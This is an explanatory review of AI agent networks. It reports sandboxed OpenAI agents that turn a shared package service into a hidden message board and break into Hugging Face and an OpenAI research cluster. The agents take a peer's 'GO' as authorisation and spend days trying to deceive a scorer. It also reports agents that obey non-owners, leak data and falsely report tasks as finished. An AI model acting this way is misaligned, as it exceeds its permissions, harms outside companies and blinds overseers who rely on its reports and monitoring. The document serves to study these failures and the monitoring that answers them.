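Li measures how irregularly each Moltbook account posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.30. Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.0. None of the themes that made Moltbook famous, such as a religion devoted to crustaceans, began with a clearly autonomous account.

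These percentages are rough at best. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts at random on one visit in ten scores about 0.95, even though nobody prompts it. An outage can have an even larger effect. An agent that posts every four hours, except for one gap of 44 hours, scores 1.4 over 21 gaps. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours in this period, and Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Accounts with irregular timing returned first, supposedly because agents needed a person to renew their credentials. But Li also explains a later surge of regular accounts by saying that scheduled agents needed no such help, which contradicts the first explanation.

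The evidence of bulk manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, posting almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the four accounts to one operator, although the variety of their texts is also consistent with several operators. The accounts mostly targeted posts with few upvotes, which probably inflates the share of first contacts that Li attributes to new posts.

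Zerhoudi and colleagues put more weight on the platform's instructions, which changed six times in 40 days. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. The researchers also attribute the surge in comments in early February to a change in the instructions, while Li's data point to the four accounts. The two datasets are hard to reconcile, since Li has 447,043 comments for a fortnight and Zerhoudi and colleagues report 2.2 million on a single day within it.

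Hou and Ji therefore call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI. For the same reason, the low reciprocity can't be attributed to the language models alone. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no memory between sessions, whereas the agents in Alisch and colleagues' repeated simulations had memories and formed lasting pairs. The checklist or the feed could also explain the low reciprocity. Moltbook could test this by giving a random half of its agents the extra step of answering comments on their own posts.

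### A channel that nobody provided

Unlike agents on Moltbook, which used links that the platform offered, agents at OpenAI made their own in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran many agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), with no tool for contacting one another. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave text there for others to find, and they came to use the service as a message board.

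| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team observed examples of both |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use brought down the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 8 July | Agents built a new board | |
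| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed their role |

The second board grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what followed. METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked with its staff on the investigation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.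 About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents seem to have joined the board because they needed help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for help with a task it had found impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A rival board was about five hours older but attracted far less traffic.

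### Who led, and what the group got wrong

After about ten hours, a newcomer with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. The newcomer had a much larger budget left, so the founder gave it the notes it had made. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often delegated parts of the work further. METR estimates that this coordinator wrote about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. It became a coordinator because it had a large budget and was willing to organise, before it had any results of its own.

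Results mattered more in the attack itself. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, but hundreds of others changed course only after a second agent had reproduced the finding and posted it. The agent that later got furthest became a coordinator, and others waited when it told them to. Agents may have listened to those that could break in because it is easy to check whether a break-in works.

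The group did much worse at working out how it would be scored, which it could not easily check. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also inspect how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. The false belief spread through a shared channel as efficiently as the discovery had, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find clues about it.

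Agents also took permission from one another on the board. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its task did not cover an attack on a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack. Some refused, and a few objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

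### What remains in dispute about the incident

OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the behaviour, whereas METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Neither report establishes how the behaviour originated. OpenAI believes that it generalised from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. A researcher suggested the same explanation to METR, but testing it was outside METR's agreed scope.

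Accounts of the agents differ in how much organisation they emphasise. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" with a boss. METR's estimates fit a looser arrangement, with several coordinators, duplicated work and conflicts over shared equipment. METR believes that the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. It also cautions that its account may exaggerate the coordination. METR's team had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. OpenAI set the period under review, which ended on 13 July, and could redact the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

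OpenAI had early warnings. Staff saw messages on the first board in May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know what the messages meant. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in at an outside company only through Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It later ran its current monitor on the records and found that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

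OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all training and evaluation where models of this strength use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company locked away the research model, paused some training, tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and began training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers. Better isolation addresses this channel, but any service that several agents can read from and write to could become another, so a developer who wants to know which agents influence one another has to look beyond the official links.

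### Agents with email and chat

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studies agents in a setting closer to an office. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers sent both ordinary requests and attacks to agents that had lasting memories, email accounts, a chat server and control of their own files and programs. The paper's eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, consumed computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

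In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. A peer that relied on such a report would wrongly credit the agent with a success, and a reputation system would record it. These cases show that such failures occur with realistic tools, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and selected the most instructive ones.

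### How common such networks are

Companies promote collaboration between agents. Fortune describes spaces on Hugging Face where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board, and a version of xAI's Grok in which four named agents debate. The developer selected the members of the Grok team, so calling a system "multi-agent" doesn't establish that its agents choose whom to consult. The 310 valid agent cards found on the public web don't establish this either, because a card shows that an agent is available but not whether another agent has ever picked it.

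Operators of marketplaces and company systems could supply the missing figures from their logs. A useful record would list the candidates an agent saw, the one it chose and how the work turned out. Without the list of candidates, researchers could not tell whether an orchestrator had compared twenty suppliers or had only one approved supplier.

The OpenAI incident doesn't provide a general rate either. OpenAI calls unauthorised collaboration during training rare but found that its severe forms increased over one training run, and METR mentions reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents. The July evaluations combined impossible tasks, very large budgets and reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. This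 was the closest to a controlled test in any of these cases, but it measured attacks rather than how often agents seek one another out.
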